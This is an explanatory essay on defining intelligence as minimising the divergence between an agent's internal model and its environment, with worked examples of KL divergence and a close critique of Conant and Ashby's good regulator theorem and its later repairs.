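# Can intelligence be defined as minimising the divergence between an agent's internal model and its environment?

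## The proposed definition and three ways to read it

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but one proposal is that an agent is intelligent to the degree that it makes its internal model and its environment agree. An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, a bacterium or a chess program. Its environment is everything outside it that affects what it observes, and its internal model is whatever inside it carries information about that environment. A divergence is a mathematical measure of how far the two disagree, so the technical version of the proposal defines intelligence as keeping this measure small.

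Much of the definition's appeal is that prediction seems central to intelligent behaviour. Someone crossing a road has to anticipate where the cars will be, and a chess player has to anticipate replies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google and the author of *What is Intelligence?* (2025), told the Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, that the point of having a brain is to predict the futures that different actions would lead to and pick the better one. He had long known the idea, which he traces back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, but he had not expected it to work by brute force. In 2015 his team was building next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, and he knew nobody who thought this would lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind after talking at length in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google language model that had learnt by predicting text. LaMDA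 could write short working programs that were absent from its training data and explain why a joke was funny.

The definition also appeals because two formal results seem to make modelling necessary. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is the part of a system whose actions limit how much the outcome varies. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, later developed the free-energy principle, under which any system that persists can be described as keeping its variational free energy low. This quantity is an upper bound on how surprising the system's sensations are. If both results applied as widely as their citations suggest, nothing could control its surroundings, or even go on existing, without a model of them.

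### Authors who come close

The nearest published definition is in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), which defines intelligence as the capacity to accumulate evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they cause, and the evidence for it is the probability it gave to what the agent observed. The paper holds that every part of mental life serves to increase this evidence. In perception an agent updates its beliefs, in learning it updates the model's parameters, and in action it selects what it expects will bring in more evidence. The paper cites the good regulator theorem as a forerunner.

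Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, reach a similar idea from machine learning. Their principle of self-consistency is that an intelligent system seeks a model that minimises the discrepancy between what it observed and what it can regenerate from its compressed record. They say this must be paired with a principle of parsimony, for a reason discussed below.

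The philosophers of cognitive science Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) give a more guarded version in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*. They treat biological intelligence as accurate prediction in the service of adaptive control, and add that "prediction is not everything". According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas sees intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. Sympathisers thus tend to add something about compression, control or influence to the bare proposal, which raises the question of whether these additions, rather than prediction itself, account for intelligence.

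### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

A probability model gives each possible observation a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose it rains on 80% of days in some town, and a newcomer's model puts the chance of rain at 50%. Measuring how wrong the model is requires a way to score its forecast for a single day and a way to average those scores across days.

The score for a single day is the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Natural logarithms give the surprisal in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). The newcomer scores 0.693 nats on a wet or a dry day. A long-time resident who knows the true odds scores 0.223 nats on a wet day and 1.609 on a dry one. The surprisal is zero for an event to which the model gave probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches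 zero.

The resident's average is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats. This is the entropy of the weather, its average unpredictability, and nobody who knows only the long-run odds can get a lower average. In a town where it rained every day, the entropy would be zero.

The newcomer averages 0.693 nats, which is 0.193 more than the resident. That excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true distribution p to the model m:

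D(p ‖ m) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / m(x)]

For the rain, this is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

The divergence is also not symmetric. If we swap the two distributions, so that the average uses the newcomer's 50% instead of the town's 80%, the result is 0.223 nats. The difference between the two directions is small here, but it can be enormous. If a model treats rain as certain, the divergence from the town to that model is infinite, because dry days do occur and the model gives them zero probability. In the other direction it is only 0.223 nats (the same figure as before, by coincidence), because the one outcome the model allows is common. A definition of intelligence based on "the divergence between model and environment" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the direction.

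### Model error, inference gap and preference gap

The proposed definition also does not specify which distributions to compare. In this literature, the same description is used for three different KL divergences, and an agent can do well on one while doing badly on the others.

The model error is the divergence from the true distribution of observations to the distribution the agent's model predicts:

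model error = D( p(o) ‖ m(o) )

where o stands for observations. The newcomer's 0.193 nats is a model error. This is the most literal reading of the proposal, since it sets the agent's model directly against the world. But there are two ways to reduce it, as Poth and colleagues point out for prediction error in general: revise the model, or change the world until the predictions come true. In one of their examples, an electronic temperature controller compares a voltage for the measured temperature with a voltage for the desired one, and drives whatever can change the temperature until the difference shrinks. One can read the setpoint as a prediction that the device makes true. The newcomer has a similar option. They could move to a town where it rains on half of all days, and their model error would fall to zero without their having learnt anything.

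The inference gap concerns a single judgement. Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, given how likely that evidence was under each possibility. The inference gap is the divergence from what the agent now believes to what Bayes' rule would have it believe under its own model:

inference gap = D( q(s) ‖ m(s | o) )

Here s is a hidden state of the world, q is the agent's current belief about it, and m(s | o) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after observation o. Suppose the newcomer is in a windowless office when a colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. In the newcomer's model, this happens on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, so from even odds Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance of rain. If the newcomer settles on 70%, the inference gap is 0.154 nats. If they settle on 90%, the gap is zero, but that belief is still too low, because someone who started from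 the town's true odds would have reached 97%. A zero inference gap means that an agent has reasoned correctly from its own assumptions, which may be wrong.

The preference gap brings in goals. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, note that Bayesian inference by itself contains no goals, so they write an agent's wishes as a separate distribution over the observations it would like to have. The agent then chooses actions a that bring the outcomes it expects close to the outcomes it prefers, g(o):

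preference gap = D( m(o | a) ‖ g(o) )

Suppose the newcomer wants to arrive at work dry, expressed as a 99% preference for dry over wet. They know that it rains on 80% of days, and they expect to get wet on all of those days if they leave their umbrella at home. The preference gap for leaving it at home is then 3.19 nats. If they take the umbrella, they expect to get wet on only 5% of days, and the gap is 0.04 nats.

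Millidge and colleagues show that closing a preference gap means seeking preferred outcomes while also keeping the range of expected outcomes broad, which is not quite the same as getting what one wants as often as possible. They use this to explain a well-known oddity in choice experiments. When one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often pick the worse option on about a tenth of trials. Their model of the odds is accurate, yet they win about 82% of the time when they could win 90%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may be worthwhile in environments that change. That is plausible, but even in a very simple task, minimising divergence is a different target from achieving the best available performance.

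The model error is the only one of these quantities that includes the environment's own distribution. The inference gap compares two of the agent's beliefs and depends on the environment only through the observation that prompted them. The preference gap compares what the agent expects with what it wants, so an agent that wants to stay dry and wrongly expects its umbrella to keep out the rain can have a tiny preference gap and still get wet.

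Several of the papers above deliberately combine the readings. An agent's average surprisal is the entropy of its observations plus its model error (0.500 + 0.193 for the newcomer), so an agent that accumulates evidence in Friston and colleagues' sense can improve its score by predicting better or by finding something more predictable to look at. Friston and colleagues also write preferences into the model as prior beliefs. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) goes further and puts perception and action under one KL divergence, from the actual distribution of an agent's inputs and internal variables to a target distribution that serves as both its model and its preferences. The agent reduces this divergence by using perception to fit its beliefs to the world and action to fit the world to its beliefs. This is a simple way to design agents,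 but it has a drawback as a measure of intelligence, because the single number does not show whether the agent learnt something or only changed its surroundings to suit what it already believed.

### What an operational definition has to do

How good a definition of intelligence is depends partly on its purpose. The mid-twentieth-century philosopher Rudolf Carnap, writing about probability, argued that when an exact concept replaces a vague everyday one, we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is correct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's four tests to intelligence: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. For example, defining intelligence as a person's time over 100 metres would be exact but would fail the similarity test.

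An operational definition specifies what to measure and how the measurement ranks agents. Carnap's tests give five fairly concrete requirements for this proposal.

The divergence is harder to measure than the rain example suggests, because outside toy cases nobody knows the true distribution of observations. Ma and colleagues add that for data such as images the KL divergence can be intractable or even ill-defined. Real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and if the model's images all fall outside that part, the divergence becomes infinite, however good the model looks. Their method instead compares the agent's internal code for an image with its internal code for the regenerated image. This makes the calculation tractable, but the comparison then takes place entirely inside the agent.

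The measurement then has to rank agents. Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, concepts that compare them, and concepts that assign them a number. The words "to the degree that" make the proposed definition at least comparative. But a model's error is always relative to a particular environment. If one agent is 0.193 nats off about rain and another is 2 nats off about share prices, we can't tell which is more intelligent unless the definition specifies which environments count and how to weight them.

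The measure should score plainly unintelligent things at or near the bottom. Friston and colleagues apply their account at every scale "from rocks to rockstars", and hold that everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that it makes little sense to deny intelligence to mushrooms or bacteria. Bacteria respond to their surroundings in useful ways, so one can accept that they are intelligent without accepting that rocks are. Saying that a rock is intelligent only to a very small degree helps only if the measure gives it a low score, and a rock could score well because little that happens to it is surprising. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), who prefer to define intelligence as flexible problem-solving, argue in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* that a definition should reach beyond humans without becoming so broad that it explains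 nothing.

A definition of intelligence must rank clearly intelligent agents near the top, including those working on difficult problems. A physicist studying a problem that nobody understands has a large error in her model of it, but she should not rank below someone who studies only a clock.

Finally, there must be no trivial way to score well. A person who shuts their eyes and predicts darkness has a model error of zero. Ma and colleagues observe that a large enough model can trivially fit any training data, remark that "having a photographic memory is not intelligence", and add parsimony to rule this out. Hafner and colleagues identify a subtler loophole, which is that the KL divergence can describe any system that has settled down, if one chooses the system's actual behaviour as its target. An observer who can choose the preferences afterwards can say that a stone prefers to lie where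 it is, which makes its preference gap zero.

### Requiring a good model and having one

Arguments for the proposal often slide from "intelligence requires a good model" to "intelligence is having a good model", which sounds similar but claims more. Winning a marathon requires a sound heart, but many people with sound hearts could not run a mile. If a good model is only necessary for intelligence, we can infer that an intelligent agent has a good model, but not that an agent with a good model is intelligent.

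For the proposal to be a definition, an agent must be intelligent if and only if it has a good model of its environment. Since the proposal is a matter of degree, the agent with the smaller divergence must also be the more intelligent of any two. The definition is therefore much easier to refute than the necessary condition alone. An intelligent agent without a good model would refute both, while an unintelligent agent with a good model would refute only the definition.

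Chen is sympathetic to prediction-based definitions of intelligence, but he thinks existing ones do not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit the agent. His own definition therefore has two parts, the ability to predict accurately and the ability to gain from the predictions. By adding the second part, he in effect concedes that intelligence involves more than a good model.

Whatever its exact scope, the good regulator theorem can support only half of the proposal. Conant and Ashby concluded that a regulator that does its job as well as possible has a model, but they did not show that a system with a model will regulate anything.

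## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

Engineers who design a controller for something complicated, such as the air traffic around New York, often start by building a model of it. Before 1970 they mostly regarded this as optional. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that it is necessary. They also had the brain in mind, because it regulates its owner's chances of survival and so must be a model if every good regulator must be one. Their theorem is much narrower than the title. It concerns whether a regulator's actions follow a fixed rule, and it contains no measure of how closely a model matches its environment.

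### The setup

Conant and Ashby describe regulation in terms of five sets of events, which they illustrate with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances D are whatever makes the task vary, such as the bird's angle and the wind direction. The system S is what happens to the bird and the gun, and the regulator R is what happens in the hunter's brain. Each combination of a system event and a regulator event leads to exactly one outcome in Z. The goal set G is the subset of Z in which the shot hits.

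They begin with an intuitive standard, on which a regulator is good if the outcome always falls in G. They then mention two alternatives. If the outcomes are numbers, one can ask whether they stay close to zero on average, and for any outcomes at all one can ask whether their entropy is low. Conant and Ashby choose entropy, because it also works for outcomes that we can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. An optimal regulator, for the rest of the paper, is one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

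H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

Conant and Ashby expect the standards to agree in most practical cases, but they grant that a mathematician could construct exceptions. The theorem does not use the goal set.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof takes the system's behaviour as given, so each state s has a fixed probability p(s). A regulator is a rule that gives the probability p(r | s) of each action r in each state s. Together, p(s) and p(r | s) determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore the entropy of the outcomes.

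Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator acts according to a mapping h from the system's states, S, to the regulator's actions, R. A mapping assigns exactly one action to each state, so this regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call it a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". The word "model" has only this meaning in the theorem.

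The main step is the lemma that, in any given state of the system, an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. Suppose that in state s an optimal regulator sometimes took an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting slightly towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so it was not optimal.

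For example, suppose z₁ happens 60% of the time and z₂ 40%, and 20 percentage points of each come from the regulator's mixing in state s. The entropy is 0.971 bits. If the regulator instead always produces z₁ in state s, the split becomes 80 to 20 and the entropy falls to 0.722 bits.

The lemma relies on the concavity of entropy. If we plot entropy against the amount of probability moved from z₂ to z₁, the curve is an arch that peaks where the two outcomes are equally likely and falls on either side. A regulator that mixes is between the two ends of the curve, so shifting probability in at least one direction always lowers the entropy. The entropy is therefore lowest at an end, where the regulator has stopped mixing.

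The lemma still allows an optimal regulator some randomness, because two actions may lead to the same outcome in state s, and tossing a coin between them then doesn't change the entropy. For each state, Conant and Ashby therefore pick one of the actions the regulator uses there and have it take that action every time. The outcomes stay the same, so the new regulator is still optimal, and it is now a mapping from S to R. They complete the proof by calling it the simplest one "in an obvious sense".

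Conant and Ashby also assume, for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption can easily be false, but the proof doesn't need it, because the argument for the lemma applies to each optimal regulator separately.

### Three small cases

The mapping can amount to a great deal or to nothing at all. Imagine a pointer on a dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The wind pushes the pointer S steps from 0, where S is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A regulator then pushes it a further R steps, and one step beyond 3 brings it back to 0. The final position is

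Z = S + R modulo 4

where "modulo 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. A regulator that acts at random leaves the pointer equally likely to be anywhere, which is 2 bits of entropy. One that always pushes by the same amount does no better. But a regulator that can see S can push by R = c − S (again modulo 4) for some fixed c, so that the pointer always ends up at c and the entropy is zero. To finish at 0, for instance, it answers winds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 with pushes of 0, 3, 2 and 1.

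Of the three cases, this one fits the paper's title best. Each wind has its own response, so someone who saw only the regulator's actions could work out the wind exactly. But every choice of c does equally well, so the four optimal regulators have four different outcome distributions, while the paper assumes there is only one. A regulator's actions can also reveal the wind exactly without being optimal. If the regulator simply copies the wind, with R = S, the pointer ends at 0 half the time and at 2 the other half, which is 1 bit of entropy.

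Now suppose we care only whether the final position is odd or even. Random action leaves 1 bit of entropy. The regulator can reduce this to zero by not pushing when S is even and pushing by one step when S is odd. This mapping is many-to-one, since winds of 0 and 2 get the same response, as do winds of 1 and 3. The regulator's actions reveal only one of the two bits needed to identify S. One can still reasonably call this a model, just as an underground railway map is a model that leaves out distances.

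The odd-or-even case also leaves room for needless randomness. Pushing by two steps has the same effect as not pushing, and pushing by three has the same effect as pushing by one. A regulator could therefore toss a coin to choose between 0 and 2 when S is even, and between 1 and 3 when S is odd. It would be optimal, but its actions would not be a function of S. The regulator that copies the wind is optimal here too, because S + S is always even. Both it and the regulator that uses only two actions pass the paper's test of simplicity, because Conant and Ashby's procedure removes randomness but not unnecessary distinctions.

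Finally, suppose we move the dial indoors, where the wind can't reach it, so that Z = R. A regulator that always pushes by two steps gives Z an entropy of zero. It ignores the wind, yet it still counts as a model of the wind, because assigning the action 2 to every value of S is a mapping. A regulator that tracked the wind perfectly would give Z an entropy of 2 bits, the worst possible result.

Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a similar example from golf. The ground slopes so steeply toward the hole that the ball goes in whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is trivially a function of the hole's location, but nobody would call the putter a model of that location.

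| Outcome that matters | Lowest entropy if the regulator ignores S | Lowest entropy if it sees S | What the actions reveal about S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position, outdoors | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Odd or even, outdoors (two actions) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Final position, indoors (constant action) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these cases, the entropy a regulator removes by responding to the wind equals the information its actions carry about the wind. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, had already found that regulation is closely tied to the information shared between a regulator and the system it opposes. That relation comes in degrees, but the 1970 theorem leaves it out. By the theorem's definition, all three regulators in the table are equally optimal and equally models.

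### How the title outruns the theorem

The title refers to every good regulator, but Conant and Ashby concede in the paper that their theorem does not cover them all. Some optimal regulators are not models, such as the one that tosses coins in the odd-or-even case, but Conant and Ashby dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues conclude that the paper does not strictly succeed even on its own terms, because it shows only that some good regulators are models. They credit the mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth with noticing this earlier, in blog posts from 2016 and 2021 respectively.

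Baez got stuck on the paper because it uses basic mathematical notation in non-standard ways and never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion. He published his own guess at the core of the theorem, and argued that it is unclear whether the paper demonstrates what it sets out to prove. For example, the abstract claims that the best and simplest regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system. Mathematicians normally use this word for a correspondence that works in both directions, so that one could recover the system from the regulator. The theorem provides only a mapping from the system to the regulator, and if that mapping is constant, nothing about the system can be recovered. Conant and Ashby were aware of the danger. They remark that one could seemingly make almost any claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions", before settling on a definition that they consider worth stating.

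The restriction to simple regulators matters little to an engineer. If some mapping from S to R is as good as any other regulator, the engineer can search only the mappings, which is one of the uses Conant and Ashby suggest. The restriction matters a lot to someone who wants to infer what is inside an existing animal, because evolution may have produced one of the complex regulators. Thobani also doubts that a regulator without randomness is always the simplest to build. A device that responds identically every time could take more work to make than a slightly noisy one.

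The proof also lets the regulator's action depend on S itself, which in effect assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. Wentworth points out that in the paper's opening diagram, the disturbances instead feed into the system and the regulator separately. The difference matters when the regulator's information is imperfect. Suppose the regulator of the outdoor dial has a wind gauge that is right 90% of the time and otherwise reads one step too high (or 0 when the true figure is 3). Its best policy is to act as if the gauge is right, which puts the pointer in the intended position 90% of the time and leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. In a given wind it will usually take one action and occasionally another. Its actions are therefore not a function of S, so the best possible regulator with that gauge fails the paper's definition of a model. Most animals are in a similar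 position, because their senses give them only partial and noisy information about their surroundings.

Even when the theorem applies, it constrains what a regulator does but not the mechanism it uses. A regulator of the outdoor dial might calculate c − S, look up the answer in a table with four rows, or consist of a gear that turns backwards as the wind turns the pointer forwards. None of these has to contain anything that predicts the wind. Thobani concludes that the paper's notion of a model is too permissive for the theorem to be evidence that agents need internal models. In his view, a model has to make predictions that represent something in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. He finds the two notions conflated in the literature. For example, the psychologist Martin Seligman and his co-authors cite the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models,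 but by models they mean representations a person could use to simulate possible futures.

### Regulators that respond to errors

Conant's earlier paper had distinguished two kinds of regulator. A cause-controlled regulator responds to a disturbance directly, while an error-controlled one responds only after the disturbance has changed what it regulates. Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow. Part of its brain monitors the temperature of its blood and makes the body generate more heat when the temperature drops, which is error control. The cow also uses cause control. If someone blows ice-cold air past it, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

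Conant and Ashby consider error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error has to happen before the regulator can react, and so the entropy of the outcome can never reach zero. Conant showed in the 1969 paper that error-controlled regulators work by exploiting patterns in the sequence of inputs.

The 1970 theorem is meant to apply to both error control and cause control, but Conant and Ashby say that the modelling is stronger under cause control. In that case, the regulator and the system receive the same disturbance, and if two disturbances would put the system in the same state, the regulator must respond to both with the same action. Under error control, the regulator's actions are only a mapped version of the system's states.

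The proof does not easily accommodate feedback. The action depends on the state of the system, and the outcome depends on both, but the outcome does not affect the action. Devices that sense only the variable they control, such as room thermostats, rely on the outcome affecting the action. One could count the previous outcome as part of S, since Conant and Ashby allow their variables to depend on earlier events. But the theorem then amounts to little more than the claim that such a device may as well respond to the same reading in the same way each time.

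### Low entropy and good outcomes

A more basic objection is that a predictable outcome may be a bad one. Suppose a city's cleaners can clear rubbish from the streets on calm days, but on windy days it blows back. If 70% of days are calm and the cleaners work whenever it helps, the streets are clean on 70% of days, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.881 bits. If the cleaners stay at home, the streets are dirty every day and the entropy is zero. By the paper's standard, the optimal regulator does nothing, and because doing nothing is a constant response, it also counts as a model of the weather.

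One can defend Conant and Ashby by saying that they never equated low entropy with good results. They list several standards of success and openly choose one, so a "good" regulator could just mean one that is good at making things regular. This reading defends the theorem, but it changes the meaning of the title, and Conant and Ashby first define a good regulator by a set of good outcomes.

Thobani offers a more charitable interpretation. In many practical problems, the good outcomes fall within a narrow range, and keeping the outcome there requires keeping its entropy low. One of his reviewers suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought of keeping entropy low as the hard part, and of the range's location as more a matter of choice. This is a fair description of the outdoor dial. A regulator that can hold the pointer at 3 can hold it at 0 just as easily, so its owner can choose the position.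 But keeping the streets dirty is much easier than keeping them clean, so the description fits them poorly.

Wentworth replies that we can choose which variable's entropy to measure, so we can recode the problem to make bad outcomes more random than good ones. Suppose clean streets have a utility of −1 and dirty streets −3. (If utility has an upper limit, we can make it negative by subtracting a constant, which doesn't change which choice is better.) We then attach one coin toss to each clean day and three to each dirty day, and measure the entropy of the whole record. Each toss adds 1 bit. If the cleaners stay at home, the record has 3 bits of entropy per day. If they work, it has an average of 1.6 bits from the coins and 0.881 bits from the uncertainty about whether the day is clean, for a total of 2.48, so cleaning the streets is now the optimal policy.

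The recoding is not exact, because the uncertainty about the outcome still counts towards the total. If dirty streets had a utility of −2, cleaning would score worse than staying at home (2.18 bits compared with 2), even though it has the higher expected utility (−1.3 compared with −2). Adjusting each utility for the outcome's probability fixes this, but the utilities then depend on the regulator's own behaviour. Multiplying all the utilities by a large number also makes the discrepancy relatively small.

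Wentworth admits that Conant and Ashby's proof does not cover his recoding. In their setup, the action and the state of the system completely determine the outcome, whereas the coin tosses add randomness. His reply shows that minimising entropy is a more flexible goal than it looks, but the proof does not extend to his recoding, so the 1970 theorem is still not a result about good outcomes. He needed a different theorem for that, which uses expected utility and is discussed below.

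### How people have used the theorem

Conant and Ashby end by applying their theorem to the brain: "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment". This follows only if the brain is an optimal regulator, with no needless randomness and a complete view of what it regulates. They offer no evidence that any brain meets these conditions. Even if one did, it would be a model only in the sense that its actions were a function of the state of its surroundings, which is also true of the constant regulator indoors.

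Later authors have often repeated the title as if it were the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) fully accepts that every good regulator must contain a model of its system, although its purpose is to deny that the theorem shows machines to be conscious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) more carefully limits the result to minimal regulators and adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Critics of the 1970 paper, as Ruffini (2025) summarises them in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, say that its definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish its main claim.

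Conant and Ashby's theorem has no notion of approximation. A regulator either acts according to a mapping or does not, and the theorem does not apply to one that falls even slightly short of optimal. The only quantity minimised is the entropy of the outcome, which is not a divergence between a model and the world. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) nevertheless says that Conant and Ashby held that a good regulator must contain "a good approximation" of the system. This misreading is tempting because, if they had proved it, one might hope to show that better regulators have closer approximations, which would give the proposed definition of intelligence some mathematical support. Ruffini does define model content as a matter of degree: it is the number of bits by which knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world.

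## Later theorems that repair or replace the 1970 result

Since 2021, several authors have tried to prove something closer to the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. Some keep the paper's setup but give the regulator only partial information about the system. Others change what counts as a model. Control theorists had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way in the 1970s, with the internal model principle.

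### Acting on partial information

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, removes the assumption that the regulator observes the whole system. The regulator receives an observation X, which may reveal the system's state S only partly, and then takes an action R. The outcome depends on S and R. He also changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility, so it aims for good outcomes rather than predictable ones.

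The posterior P(s | x) is the probability that the system is in state s, given observation x. If U(s, r) is the average utility of taking action r in state s, the expected utility of r is

Σ P(s | x) U(s, r)

where the sum runs over the states s. The observation affects this sum only through the posterior. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator therefore faces the same choice after both. When several actions tie for best, it could still pick one after the first observation and another after the second, but Wentworth counts this as needless complexity. The action of the simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the posterior.

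This covers the outdoor dial with the unreliable wind gauge, which the 1970 theorem could not cover. A reading of 2 means a 90% chance that the wind is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 1, so the regulator should push by two steps to bring the pointer to 0. If the gauge's display also turned red or blue at random, the colour would not change the posterior, and the simplest optimal regulator would ignore it.

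Wentworth concludes that this regulator is equivalent to one that calculates the posterior, discards the observation and then acts. But as with the 1970 theorem, a look-up table would do equally well, and so would a constant response if one action is best after every observation.

### When memory is costly

Wentworth's second theorem does constrain what is inside the regulator. The regulator first sees X and keeps a summary, M. Later it receives a second signal, Y, and has to act on M and Y alone. Wentworth thinks of Y as selecting which game the regulator has to play.

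The theorem has four conditions. The regulator must act optimally. Its information must arrive in two stages, so that it has to carry some from the first to the second. It must be penalised for storing information, so that M holds no more than optimal play requires. The later signals must be varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, optimal play differs for at least one signal.

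M takes the same value for two observations exactly when they lead to the same posterior. If the posteriors are equal, the best response to every later signal is also the same, so a summary that distinguished the observations would waste memory. If the posteriors differ, the best response to some signal also differs, so a summary that merged the observations would sometimes produce the wrong action. Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal way to respond. He argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption, but only sketches why.

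For example, suppose the system consists of two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The regulator sees both, and a later signal indicates which one it must report. Observations 00 and 01 require different reports if the signal indicates the second bit, and 00 and 10 do if it indicates the first. Any two different observations require different reports under at least one signal, so the regulator's summary must distinguish all four, which takes two bits of memory. If the signal always indicates the first bit, the regulator can report correctly every time with one bit of memory, storing nothing about the second bit.

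The fourth condition is more demanding than this example suggests. Suppose the regulator sees a bit unclearly, so that it is sometimes 90% sure the bit is a 1 and sometimes only 60% sure. If its task is to report the more likely value, it reports 1 in both cases and doesn't need to remember how sure it was. It does need to remember if it might later be offered a bet that wins one point if the bit is 1 and loses three if it is 0, because that bet is worth taking only when the probability of a 1 is above 75%. The regulator has to store exact probabilities only if the possible tasks include something like a bet at every relevant set of odds.

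Of the theorems in this section, this one gives the proposed definition the most support. The posterior comes from the true probabilities, so a regulator that meets the conditions has stored the distinctions a well-informed Bayesian would draw. But it may store them in any code, such as four arbitrary marks in the two-bit case. M is also a belief about the present case only. The general knowledge of how observations relate to the system is in whatever turns X into M.

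The theorem also applies only to optimal regulators, so it can't show that a better regulator has a more accurate summary. Training doesn't guarantee that a neural network plays optimally or force it to store as little as possible. One reader therefore overstated the result in commenting that it lets us prove, under plausible conditions, that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models.

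### Low entropy with partial information

Wentworth was unsure whether his first theorem would hold for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose the best action for each observation separately, but entropy depends on the outcomes pooled across all observations. For example, a regulator might always produce outcome 1 after one gauge reading and outcome 2 after another. Each reading then leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, but if the two readings are equally common, the pooled outcomes have 1 bit of entropy.

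*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) adapts Conant and Ashby's proof to show that the 1970 result does hold. If a regulator chooses randomly between two actions after some observation, and the actions lead to different distributions of outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking one of them, because entropy is concave.

Responding differently to two observations that give the same posterior amounts to mixing, so the same reasoning applies. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the posterior here too. Harwood's proof also allows the outcome to be partly random.

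Harwood stresses that the result is about a regulator's behaviour, and implies nothing about its internal structure except that it must be able to produce that behaviour. He adds that "posterior" can be read here as an ordinary conditional probability, without implying that the regulator believes or updates anything. In some setups a good regulator responds to every observation with the same action.

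A commenter on Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat keeps the temperature steady without modelling anything, and that the theorem, like the 1970 one, leaves out the feedback a thermostat relies on. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model and pointed the commenter to the internal model principle for systems that run continuously.

### The internal model principle

Suppose a draught drains one kilowatt of heat from a room, and a controller makes a heater supply half a kilowatt for every degree the room is below its target. The temperature settles two degrees below the target, where the heater replaces the heat lost to the draught. A more sensitive controller would leave a smaller shortfall but could never eliminate it, because the heater would be off if the room were at its target.

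Engineers solve this with integral action. The controller also keeps a running total I, which grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm, and adds this total to the heating. If e(t) is the shortfall at time t and k is a small positive number, the total changes by the rule

I(t + 1) = I(t) + k e(t)

Once everything has settled, the total no longer changes, so the shortfall must be zero. The total then stays at one kilowatt, following the rule I(t + 1) = I(t), which a constant draught also follows. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

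Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that for linear systems such a copy is necessary if regulation is to survive small changes in the system. Presetting the heater to one kilowatt would also work, but only until the draught or the heater changed slightly. Their result requires feedback from the regulated variable and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics of the disturbances and of any target signal. Later authors usually cite Francis and Wonham's 1976 follow-up in *Automatica*, *The internal model principle of control theory*.

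The intuition is that once the error is zero, it gives the controller no more information, but the disturbance continues, so the controller has to generate the cancelling signal itself. As Ruffini explains, a constant disturbance requires an integrator, and a regular wave requires an oscillator. The principle requires exact regulation, so it doesn't apply to a simple on/off thermostat, which has no integrator and lets the temperature cycle around its target.

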